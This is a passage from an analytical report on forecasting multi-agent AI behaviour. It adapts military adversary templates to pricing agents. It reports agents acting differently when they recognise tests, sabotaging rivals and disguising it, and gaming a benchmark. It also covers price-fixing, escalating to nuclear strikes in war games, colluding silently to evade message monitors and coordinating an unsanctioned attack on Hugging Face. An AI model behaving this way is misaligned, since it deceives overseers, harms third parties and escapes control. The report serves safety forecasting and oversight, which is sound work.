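A developer that doesn't know which agents its own will compete with can test against several plausible groups and publish a separate forecast for each. If the rate of price agreements is 2% against simple pricing programs and 30% against other language models, a marketplace operator that knows which kind of agents its sellers use can choose the relevant figure. Averaging the two would hide the difference.

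Artificial incentives are harder to fix. Agents in Emergence's towns died when their energy ran out. A pricing agent faces no such threat, so the thefts in those towns are weak evidence about how it would treat a rival. The models in the vending test knew that their customers and suppliers were simulated, so they may have lied more readily. Anthropic's market for its employees' belongings reduced this problem by having agents trade real goods. But as Williams and colleagues point out, letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to forecast.

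Short tests can also miss behaviour that appears late. The DeepMind swarm had correctly solved 37 of its 71 problems before one agent found the way to cheat. The trick then spread through the agents' shared library, and within 27 minutes the swarm had "solved" the remaining 34. Projecting an early trend forward can also overestimate later misbehaviour. In the mixed Emergence town, crimes rose quickly and then levelled off.

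Akkil and colleagues noticed that their towns began to diverge within the first week, and suggest that early records could predict how a long run will end. They saw this after the runs had finished, so the idea still needs testing on new runs. The developer of a pricing agent can often simulate the whole period instead of predicting its outcome from early records. Thirty days of hourly price changes is only 720 rounds, which software can play much faster than real time. The developer can also start some runs with the notes and price history that an agent has accumulated in a real market.

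### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Williams and colleagues measured it for GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each transcript came from a test or from real use. They also searched the acting model's reasoning for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how it is overseen or graded, and for statements that it was being tested for alignment.

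| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classifies the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning contains metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76.0% |
| Reasoning mentions a test of alignment | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |

The first row shows how different the tests looked, mostly because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It doesn't show that the acting model noticed, because only the separate copy was asked. The other two rows cover only what the model wrote in its reasoning, so they could miss recognition it never expressed.

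Suppose a pricing agent joins agreements in 10% of the markets it takes for real ones, but in only 2% of those it takes for tests. If it recognises three-quarters of the test markets, the developer will measure a rate of 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4%. More runs will make this estimate more precise but won't move it closer to 10%. The developer can't apply a standard correction either, because some models may behave worse when they think nobody real is affected.

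One reply is to make the tests more realistic. On all three measures, the rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones. Agents that use tools are harder to replay, because the files and services they used may have changed since. Using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They then showed a second model, the judge, one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. The judge wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the first model had none of these resources, and 49.5% when it had all of them. A score of 50% would mean that this judge couldn't tell them apart, though a better judge might still find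 differences.

An operator can also check the forecast against deployment records, using the same definitions and classifier as in the tests. It could let a new pricing agent into a small share of markets first. If the tests predicted agreements in 4% of markets but agreements form in 45 of the first 500 (9%), the 95% interval for the real rate is about 7% to 12%. Chance in those 500 markets is then unlikely to explain the gap, and the operator should look for differences between the test and the marketplace before letting the agent into more markets.

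The operator may need to repeat the comparison as sellers change their prompts and new rivals arrive. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, though updates to the system prompt may explain some of this variation.

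## Where assumptions about human adversaries fail for a learned agent

The U.S. Army designed its template method for human adversaries. An analyst using it normally assumes that the adversary has a stable doctrine and that its orders reveal its objective. The analyst also expects the adversary to weigh risk much as the analyst would, to use known methods, and to move no faster than a human staff can plan. These assumptions let the analyst predict behaviour that nobody has observed yet. All five are weaker for a learned agent, though some fail much worse than others.

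### A stable doctrine

An army can't change its doctrine overnight because thousands of people would have to relearn their jobs, so the way it fought last year is a good guide to how it will fight this year. A language model's past behaviour can be a less reliable guide, even though its weights don't change between updates. The same weights can produce very different behaviour when the circumstances change, and an analyst might not think to record some of the circumstances that matter.

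In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Nine games were open-ended and 12 had a deadline. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the other side's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match it. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and Payne scored them on a scale up to 1,000 that the models couldn't see.

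GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. Its median peak escalation score per game was 175 (nuclear posturing) without a deadline and 900 (beyond a threat of strategic nuclear strikes) with one. With so few games, a difference in wins at least this large would arise about 6% of the time even if deadlines had no effect. Payne also wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios, such as one about the survival of a regime, so the scenarios may explain some of the change.

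GPT-5.2's rivals misjudged it by relying on its past behaviour. On the final turn of one game, Gemini predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 tended to threaten more than it carried out. GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes. A human adversary might have done something similar, since in game theory any agent has a reason to change its behaviour when it knows which turn is the last. The marketplace operator should at least find out whether a seller's agent has a deadline, such as a contract that ends on Friday.

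The effect of language is harder to explain in this way. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a fictional country, Alpha, in a contest with a country called Beta. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons. The first nine rounds followed a fixed script, and the model chose Alpha's final move. Launching a nuclear strike always won the game, and the prompt didn't mention civilians or ethics. Touchent ran each model 30 times in each situation and language. These are some of the launch rates:

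| Model and situation | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Alpha losing | 97% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, sides level | 93% | 17% | 90% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Alpha winning | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1, Alpha winning | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, Alpha winning | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |

Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs regardless of language. Language seems to matter mainly when a model has no strong tendency to launch or hold back, and changing it doesn't always make the model more cautious, as Gemini's results in French and Portuguese show.

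The wording of the prompt also affected the launch rate. When Touchent added an instruction to write all analysis in English, Sonnet's launch rate with Alpha winning rose from 40% to 93%, although the instruction had nothing to do with the war. When the same English prompt told Sonnet to write its analysis in Japanese, the rate was 37%. Claude Opus 4.6 had translated the prompts, so translation differences could explain some of the variation in the table, but not the gap between 93% and 37%, because both of those prompts were in English.

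A model doesn't always give the same answer even when the question is identical. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts, varying the country and some of the wording. Every question was asked five times, with the answer options shuffled each time. In scenarios about escalation, all five answers agreed for only 43% of questions. That is less erratic than it sounds, because a model that chose a favourite answer to each question 84% of the time would produce about the same figure. But at least four of that model's answers would agree on more than 80% of questions, and in the study at least four agreed on only 67%. The models probably gave the same answer almost every time to some questions and varied much more on others.

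Jensen and colleagues did find tendencies that persisted across repetitions. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. Twenty-seven of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly in these scenarios, but none did in scenarios about whether a country should build nuclear weapons. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a model's measured aggressiveness on one kind of question will carry over to another. The country also mattered, as seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The benchmark can't show whether this is good strategic advice for a country in North Korea's position.

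Human doctrine also varies with conditions, so the Army's analysts draw a separate template for each type of operation. The operator can likewise draw separate templates for an agent with a deadline or one that reasons in Japanese. This takes more work because nobody has a complete list of the conditions that affect a language model's behavior.

Some developers also publish documents similar to field manuals, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These describe how each company wants its models to behave, including whose instructions take priority in a conflict. The Model Spec prohibits models from breaking the law, which is a reason to think an OpenAI model is less likely to fix prices. But GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a price floor in the vending test, where it knew that the customers weren't real.

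Two studies from 2025 measured how closely models follow these documents. *SpecEval*, by Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' specifications, with the developers' own models as judges, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, by Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, gave 12 models scenarios in which two legitimate values conflict. The models' answers diverged significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios. OpenAI's models broke OpenAI's specification much more often in the scenarios that produced a lot of disagreement.

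A specification is therefore a useful starting point for a general template, but it helps least when its principles conflict. They conflict over a price agreement, for example, if the agent's owner has told it to protect margins.

### Orders and objectives

A soldier and an analyst who read the same order both fill in what it leaves out. An agent may interpret the order differently, as with the earlier instruction to protect margins, and its response to an obstacle is even harder to predict from the instructions.

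Anthropic tested this with orders that couldn't all be carried out. In each run, three copies of one Claude model had to rewrite the same Python software, each in a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. The copies didn't know at first that the others existed. Anthropic let them work for four hours and did 120 runs for each model it tested. It based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use.

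An analyst who had all three orders could have predicted that the agents would get in each other's way, but the sabotage would have been harder to foresee. With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They interfered with one another's programs and access to the machines, and sometimes disguised what they were doing. The most natural explanation was that someone else had received different instructions, but the agents often took a long time to consider it.

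Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups. A conflict ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agents agreed on a resolution. The remaining runs never settled. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours, and 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce.

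Mythos 5 had a high rate of truces, but it wasn't always peaceful before reaching them. In some runs with both Mythos models, one agent first locked the others out, then restored their access and agreed to a truce. Anthropic also warns that models better at carrying out tasks can take forceful action more quickly and aren't necessarily better at coordinating. A forecaster should therefore predict separately whether the agents will sabotage one another and how the conflict will end.

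In many of the runs that ended well, the agents apologised in writing, removed their harmful code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a person to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, they instead held a tournament to see which language produced the fastest program. In one of these runs, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents handed over the software, abandoning their users' instructions. An analyst who relied on those instructions would have expected the Go agent to keep working towards Go.

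Differences between versions matter just as much for forecasting. A forecaster who had watched Opus 4.6 and gave a truce a probability of 0.2 in each Mythos 5 run would have had an average Brier score of about 0.63, far worse than the score from always answering 0.5. A forecaster who now gives a truce a probability of 0.98 for the next version could make the opposite mistake. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 differed just as sharply over price-fixing in the vending test.

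Results from an older version are still useful, but they should get less weight than results from the new one. If the forecaster treats the 120 Mythos 5 runs as if they came from the new model, and the new model's first five runs all end without a truce, the estimated chance of a truce only falls from 98% to 94%. If the forecaster counts the 120 old runs as ten, the same five runs lower it to 65%. The right weight depends on how much earlier updates changed the behaviour in question, so it helps to keep results from several versions.

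Training can also give an agent objectives that aren't in its orders. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 wrote that it wanted to recover lost territory without using nuclear weapons, and it kept choosing restraint even as it lost. It abandoned that restraint in games with a deadline. Payne suspects the restraint came from training in which human raters reward harmless answers, but acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this.

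Instructions still have a large effect on behaviour. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) had a small model, Mistral 7B, play eight countries over 14 simulated days. They made short changes to an 1,800-word prompt and ran each version ten times. When the model had to write down strategies for de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57%. When it had to weigh its objectives against the risk of a bad reaction, the score fell by 28%. Adding a summary of research on how conflicts escalate reduced the score by only 8%.

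An analyst could probably have guessed the direction of these effects, though not their size, so the operator should test how much an agent's behaviour depends on each part of its prompt.

### Weighing risk

Army analysts rank an adversary's courses of action by advantage and risk, starting from a common human idea of what counts as a serious loss. War games allow a direct comparison between people and models.

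In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, divided into 48 teams, play through a crisis between the United States and China near the Taiwan Strait. Over two moves, each team chose from 21 possible actions. The choices included whether to fire on Chinese vessels and how to use a new AI weapon. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o the same material and had each model simulate whole teams of players, running 80 games for each set-up.

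GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference from the human experts in how often it chose 16 of the 21 actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The more capable models were therefore less like the experts on this measure, although with only 48 human teams the comparison could easily have missed smaller differences. All three models had a stronger preference than the experts for holding fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more inclined than the experts to use the AI weapon for choosing targets.

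The models also responded to changes in the prompt in ways an analyst would not expect. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels when the briefing included the president's priorities, which were to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. Having a model write out a discussion among the players before deciding also made its choices more aggressive. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference, though an analyst would expect a commander's personality to matter much more than the format of the meeting.

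These are old models, and their behavior doesn't show that models are generally more aggressive than people. *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, describes another simulated crisis in the Taiwan Strait, with people on one committee and GPT-4 playing every member of the other. This time the people kept raising the stakes, while GPT-4 played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. This was a single exercise, so the difference may be due to the particular people or the scenario.

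*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) is a newer comparison that used six more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1. The models received the briefings and options from four crisis simulations that groups of students had already played at American universities. Each group represented a country or organisation and made one economic, one security and one political choice per round. Three of the simulations had a second round.

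In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students between 25% and 54% of the time, and Gemini and Claude matched them most often. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would match the students between 17% and 33% of the time. The students' choices in the second round may therefore have been almost no help in predicting what the models would choose. The students weren't experts, and two groups of students might also have disagreed with each other.

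Both the students and the models became more forceful in the second round. Solopova and colleagues found that Mistral's choices shifted the most and Qwen's the least, while the students escalated moderately. An analyst relying on human experience would have correctly forecast that the crisis would get worse, but would often have been wrong about what each player would do.

Payne's study had no human players, but one of its results is hard to reconcile with how people usually behave. The available actions included eight kinds of concession, from a minor one to complete surrender. No model ever chose any of them, even when it was losing badly, so an analyst who expected a losing side to offer something eventually would have been wrong in every game. The most accommodating action any model took was to return to its starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. Threats didn't work very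 well. After one side took an action at the nuclear level, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), a reply to Payne, argues that games between models provide evidence about models, not about people. This is a good objection to using the games to predict a human crisis, but a forecaster of AI agents wants evidence about models. The paper also offers an explanation for the escalation. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and say much less about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and keep their doubts private. A model that learned from this material would have a distorted picture of how real leaders weigh the risks.

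If this is right, the forecaster can partly predict an agent's attitude to risk from what people have written about its situation. A pricing agent may avoid price wars because business writing often warns about them. But the same explanation can be made to fit different results. The models in Solopova's study presumably learned from much of the same material, and they justified their choices mainly in terms of stability and cooperation. The forecaster still has to measure how an agent behaves in its own setting, and allow for the possibility that it recognises the test.

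The operator could measure the agent's attitude to risk by offering it a series of simple gambles with different stakes. For example, the agent might choose between a safe $65 a day and a price cut that earns either $192 or nothing. An agent that cares only about average profit should cut its price when the chance of success is above 65 ÷ 192, or about 34%. If it starts cutting only at 60%, it is cautious, at least with these stakes and this prompt. Repeating the test with a deadline, or in another language, would show how far the result generalizes.

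### A known repertoire

Analysts build templates from methods they have seen or can imagine, so their templates can miss strategies that a learned agent finds. In the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move that professional commentators at first took for a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000, and it went on to win the game. A forecaster with a library of expert games would have given that move almost no probability.

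Programs can also have weaknesses that no strong human player shares. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, even though amateurs could beat the new program. Its best method was to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. KataGo didn't respond to the threat until it was too late to save the stones. A strong amateur learned this method and used it to beat a KataGo-based program without a computer's help.

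Later defences were only partly successful. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained KataGo on positions from the known attack, trained it repeatedly against new attackers, and tried a different kind of neural network. Some of these defences stopped attacks that were already known, but none stopped attackers trained specifically to beat the defended program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring, which gave researchers some idea of what to look for.

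In a marketplace, for example, a seller that rents the same pricing agent as its rival could practise against it as often as it likes, and might find an odd sequence of prices that makes the rival's agent sell at a loss. Those prices would look like a malfunction to the marketplace's operator. If a seller repeats a pattern that seems to cost it money, the operator should check whether a rival's agent reacts badly to it.

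AlphaGo improved largely by playing against itself, which did not require its moves to resemble a person's. A language model learns first from human writing, and its strategies often have familiar names, which is the main argument for keeping the old templates. The models in Payne's games wrote about credibility, reputation and windows of opportunity. Gemini described its own unpredictability as a tool, an idea that the strategist Thomas Schelling had set out decades earlier. The sellers in the vending test agreed on a price and then cheated, as members of human cartels have long done.

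The tournament between the programming languages was also familiar, since people often settle technical arguments with a performance test. It was surprising mainly because nobody had suggested it to the agents. An analyst could have thought of it by listing the ways human engineers settle such arguments, including friendly ones.

Familiar methods can still appear in unfamiliar combinations. When the stakes were low, Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84% of the time. At higher levels of escalation, it went further than it had announced in 60% to 70% of cases. A person might also build trust and then exploit it, but Payne found that Claude's opponents failed to adapt even though the pattern was visible in their records. Forecasters should therefore record an agent's promises separately for small and large stakes.

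The case for expecting human strategies may also weaken as developers train agents more on task success. If a developer lets pricing agents trade with one another for millions of rounds and rewards only profit, their strategies could drift away from anything in the business literature, much as AlphaGo's moves did from human play. The operator should ask how the vendor trained the agent, and assign more probability to "none of these" if the training was mostly trial and error.

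### The pace of an organisation

A human opponent needs time to gather information, agree on a plan and pass on orders, and analysts use those delays to estimate how soon it could act. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy's advisers produced about 260,000 words of recorded discussion in 43 hours of meetings. The models in Payne's games wrote about three times as much over 329 turns, and software can do this without pausing for people to gather or sleep.

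Learned agents can also act before they talk. Anthropic points out that human organisations may spend a lot of time in meetings before they start work, whereas for an agent, explaining a task takes about as much effort as doing it. An agent therefore has less reason to talk first. In the conflict over programming languages, the sabotage came before the negotiations. An analyst who watches for signs of planning, as the Army watches for rehearsals, may see none before the agent acts.

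But agents that act quickly don't necessarily finish quickly. In another experiment, Anthropic gave groups of agents 12 hours to build a fantasy game together. A group of 80 agents running Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes to the shared code, most of which never made it into the game. Groups using newer models got most of their changes accepted, in some cases because the agents mostly avoided working on the same files. The operator should therefore estimate separately how soon one agent could cut its price and how soon several agents could carry out an agreement.

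An agent's prompt can also set its timetable. Half of Payne's 12 games with a deadline ended within two turns of the final turn. A human army might take weeks to prepare for a deadline, and an observer could watch it do so. An agent can change course on the last turn, so the deadline may be the only warning.

The best argument for keeping the old assumption is that agents still depend on slower processes. If the marketplace allows one price change a day, an agent that can decide in a second still has to wait. Suppliers take time to deliver, and some owners insist on approving large price cuts. The forecaster can often work out how soon an agent could act from the rules and the agent's permissions, without knowing how it thinks.

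Human approval slows an agent down only if the agent asks for it. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) tested when language models make a decision themselves and when they pass it to a human. The models varied widely, and neither their architecture nor their size predicted which ones would ask. Their choices became nearly optimal when they were given time to reason and told the costs of mistakes and of human review. The tests used simple yes-or-no predictions with known costs, so a pricing agent may behave differently when the cost of a mistake is unclear.

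The operator's slowness is also part of the problem. In the two days the operator needs to approve a response, an agent that changes its prices hourly can make 48 changes, while a shopkeeper who reviews prices every Monday might make none.

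## Forecasting groups of similar agents

Suppose 100 retailers in the marketplace rent the same pricing agent. Each day, each agent has a 1% chance of misreading a supplier's invoice and selling its drinks far below cost. The operator should expect an average of one such mistake a day, but it also needs to know whether the mistakes will be spread out or happen together.

If the agents make mistakes independently, the variance of the daily count (its average squared distance from the expected number) is

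np(1 − p) = 100 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99

where n is the number of agents and p is the probability for each. At least one agent makes the mistake on 63% of days, and more than five do so only about once in five years. But suppose the mistakes happen only when a supplier changes its invoice format, and that all the agents misread the new format in the same way. Then all 100 make the mistake on 1% of days, and none does on the others. The expected count is still 1, but the variance is

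n²p(1 − p) = 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 99

If the operator's staff can handle five of these mistakes a day, they will face more than that about once every 100 days instead of once every five years.

Most groups fall somewhere between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices, from 0 for independent choices to 1 for identical ones, the variance is

np(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

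A correlation of only 0.1 raises the variance to 10.8 and reduces what the operator can learn about p from a day's records. Dividing n by the last bracket gives 100 ÷ 10.9, or about 9, so the operator learns roughly as much from the 100 sellers as from nine independent ones.

Scoring the agents one at a time won't reveal any of this. A forecast of 0.01 for each agent has an expected Brier score of 0.0099 whether the agents are independent or identical. The operator should therefore also forecast and score a group outcome, such as whether more than five sellers will make the mistake on the same day.

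### Similar agents and shared causes

Copies of an agent don't always act together. If each copy makes the invoice mistake at random 1% of the time, 100 copies will behave like 100 independent agents. Their choices become correlated when something they share, such as the invoice format, determines what they all do. A developer can tell the difference by running 100 situations 100 times each. A 1% error rate would produce about 100 mistakes either way. Mistakes scattered across the situations are probably random, but if they all occur in one situation, the agents have a shared weakness.

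Anthropic describes individual agents as "low variance", meaning that they often do the same thing where different people would do different things. In an early version of its game-building experiment, 30 agents built on the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them gave their code branch the same name. When agents in another group were each asked to create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could have talked to each other first, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward.

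Low variance makes ordinary choices easier to forecast. Although nobody would have guessed the branch name in advance, a developer who had run the agent alone a few dozen times would probably have seen it repeatedly. But if those runs miss a situation, the forecast may be wrong about every agent at once.

An action can also be harmless when one agent takes it but damaging when many do. Anthropic asked a group of agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. They had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,500. The operator could find this sort of problem by testing one agent and multiplying its request rate by the number of agents. If the marketplace can answer 1,000 price requests a second, one agent sending 30 a second uses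 3% of its capacity, but 34 such agents exceed it.

### How a group settles on one choice

The branch names matched without the agents having to copy each other. When agents can see each other's choices, even a small majority can grow until nearly all of them agree. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment that De Marzo and colleagues published in *Science Advances*. The experiment used ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families. Every agent began with one of two meaningless options. One at a time, the agents saw what all the others had chosen and chose again. They had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority, but most models tended to pick the more popular option.

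De Marzo and colleagues found that every model followed the same mathematical law, which also appears in a physics model of how atoms in a magnet line up. Only one number differed between models, the "majority force", which measures how strongly the majority attracts an agent. In the simplest version of the physics model, the probability that an agent picks option A is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2βm))

where m is the share of the group holding A minus the share holding B, and β is the strength of the attraction. If 55% hold A, m is 0.1. With β at 0.5, the next agent picks A with probability 0.52, so the majority tends to shrink. With β at 2, the probability is 0.60, and the majority tends to grow until about 98% of the group agrees. The dividing line is β = 1.

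Before any agent has chosen, a forecast of 0.5 for each agent is correct, because the options are meaningless. A forecaster who treated 1,000 agents as independent would expect about 500 to end up with each option, but an even split is one of the least likely results if the majority force is strong. The forecaster should be confident that the group will agree, but give each option even odds until an early majority appears.

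The largest group that could reach agreement was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, about 80 for GPT-4o and around 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still agreed in groups of 1,000, the largest size tested. These models are all old, and the more capable ones generally reached agreement in larger groups. The experiment doesn't show how strongly agents would conform when setting real prices, where a seller that loses money by following the majority has a reason to stop.

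### Facts that only one agent knows

Groups can also do much worse than their members would alone. In a hidden-profile task, the members of a group share some facts, and each also knows some that nobody else does. The shared facts point to the wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by pooling what each member alone knows. For example, four purchasing agents might all know that one supplier is cheap and quick, while each knows of a different serious problem with it.

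Anthropic gave tasks like this to groups of four agents, for 400 episodes per model. The agents discussed two options in decisions such as hiring or buying property, then voted. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 gave a majority to the better option in about 85% of episodes. Groups running the other models did so in 17% to 36%, although a single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time. Four agents voting at random would succeed in 31% of episodes, counting a two–two tie as a failure, so for most of these models the discussion helped very little or made matters worse.

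A forecaster who had tested only the single agent would have predicted almost perfect results, and would have done better by considering how human committees behave. Anthropic notes that people fail at these tasks in the same way, because members either never mention what only they know or don't press the point once a consensus has formed. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, also found conformity and deference to authority in groups of agents. Assumptions taken from human behaviour can therefore sometimes help to forecast what AI agents will do.

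### Learning to break a rule together

Two agents that start out following a rule can also learn to break it together. *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang) studies this with an experiment that *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and builds on. Two agents work together for ten episodes. In each, both complete a task and then accept or reject the other's work. Under the rule, an agent may accept only after receiving the complete log of how the other did its task. The agents' messages are too short to carry the log, so the rule always requires them to reject. But the agents earn ten points for each verdict that matches whether the work was correct.

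If the other agent's work is correct with probability p, accepting it earns 10p points on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p). In Luo's version p was 0.87, so accepting the work earned 8.7 points on average and rejecting it, as the rule required, earned 1.3. An agent that follows the rule learns in most episodes that its verdict was wrong. Both agents remember this, and over time they start to accept work they haven't checked.

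Across ten models, this happened in 93.6% of the ten-episode runs. According to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, it became the normal pattern in 79% of runs, and both agents accepted in 66% of all episodes. Luo and colleagues say it never appears in the first episode, so a developer who tested only one episode would have forecast a rate of zero.

How both agents came to break the rule differed by model. Rzeczpospolita reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash agents openly agreed to accept each other's work in 90% of trials. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent usually (62.5%) tried accepting and earned the points, and the other then followed. With Claude Opus 4.6, both agents most often (68%) decided separately that they could ignore the rule, without telling each other. An operator who monitors only the messages would therefore catch most of the Gemini pairs but miss most of the Claude pairs.

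The agents' private notes predicted their behaviour better. After each episode, every agent wrote a reflection that it could read later. Luo and colleagues report that when a Qwen3.6 agent that had been rejecting work wrote a note relaxing the rule, it accepted work in the next episode 63.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% after other notes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2% and zero. These notes are closer to plans than to statements of motive, which may be why they predict behaviour better than the remarks about self-preservation in the earlier blackmail scenario.

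Whether "collusion" is the right word for this is debatable. Luo and colleagues stress that none of it requires an intent to deceive, and an agent that obeyed the rule would have had to reject good work forever. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, considers the behaviour a reasonable adaptation to an impossible rule at first, but worries more about its persistence. Cahyono let pairs form the habit, saved them and then told them that rewards had stopped. The pairs still accepted each other's unchecked work in 56% of episodes with GPT-6 Luna, 97% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 100% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A forecaster who looked only at the current incentives would have expected the habit to fade. Wiping both agents' memories ended the habit completely.

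Rzeczpospolita reports that joint acceptance among Gemini agents fell from 72% to zero when they were paid simply for accepting. A forecaster relying on a payoff table would have predicted the opposite. The agents seem to have broken the rule only when they could justify doing so as judging the work correctly.

Training can also change the forecast. Luo and colleagues trained a Qwen model by rewarding it for basing its verdicts on the required evidence. On ten new task sequences, both agents wrongly accepted in 1% of episodes, down from 65%, with no detectable change in how many tasks they solved.

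### The Hugging Face incident as a test of foresight

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It ran these tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have, and it meant the agents to work separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without any person telling them to.

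OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were at least 20,000, no more than 3.5% joined the attack, compared with 58% of the agents on the board. A forecaster could not apply either rate to the next set of tests, because all 700 agents that joined did so in a single episode. The agents on the board were also not a random sample. Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The agents that found it may therefore have needed little persuasion to join the attack.

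#### What was known beforehand

Anderson writes that "none of this was unanticipated". Hammond and colleagues had warned in 2025 that groups of agents could develop dangerous capabilities or goals that no single member had. In February 2026, *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues) presented a way to audit groups of cooperating agents for collusion. In May, *Voluntary Collusion in Competing LLM Agents with Secret Tools* (Zeng and Rudzicz) reported that agents voluntarily colluded in secret when it gave them an advantage, even when the researchers described the means as unfair and harmful to others. This work was good reason to list unsanctioned coordination as a possible course of action, but it didn't show how likely it was in OpenAI's tests.

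OpenAI had more specific evidence. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, heavy use by agents caused an outage in the shared software service that held the board. The leaders who handled the outage didn't know about the board or understand its significance. They had the service rebuilt, which happened to erase the board, and the tests resumed. By 8 July, the agents had set up a new board.

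OpenAI could also have known that many of the agents would get stuck, because the evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

#### The missing template

To forecast what would happen after one agent broke out of its test environment, OpenAI needed a template for unsanctioned coordination. Forecasting whether an agent would break out, or how many tasks the agents would solve, didn't require a group template. The template could have read roughly as follows. Agents stuck on impossible tasks look for help once their ordinary attempts fail. They communicate through any shared service where one agent can leave something that another can read. They then pool their discoveries, divide the work and try things that none of them could do alone. The first indicator is one agent answering another's message.

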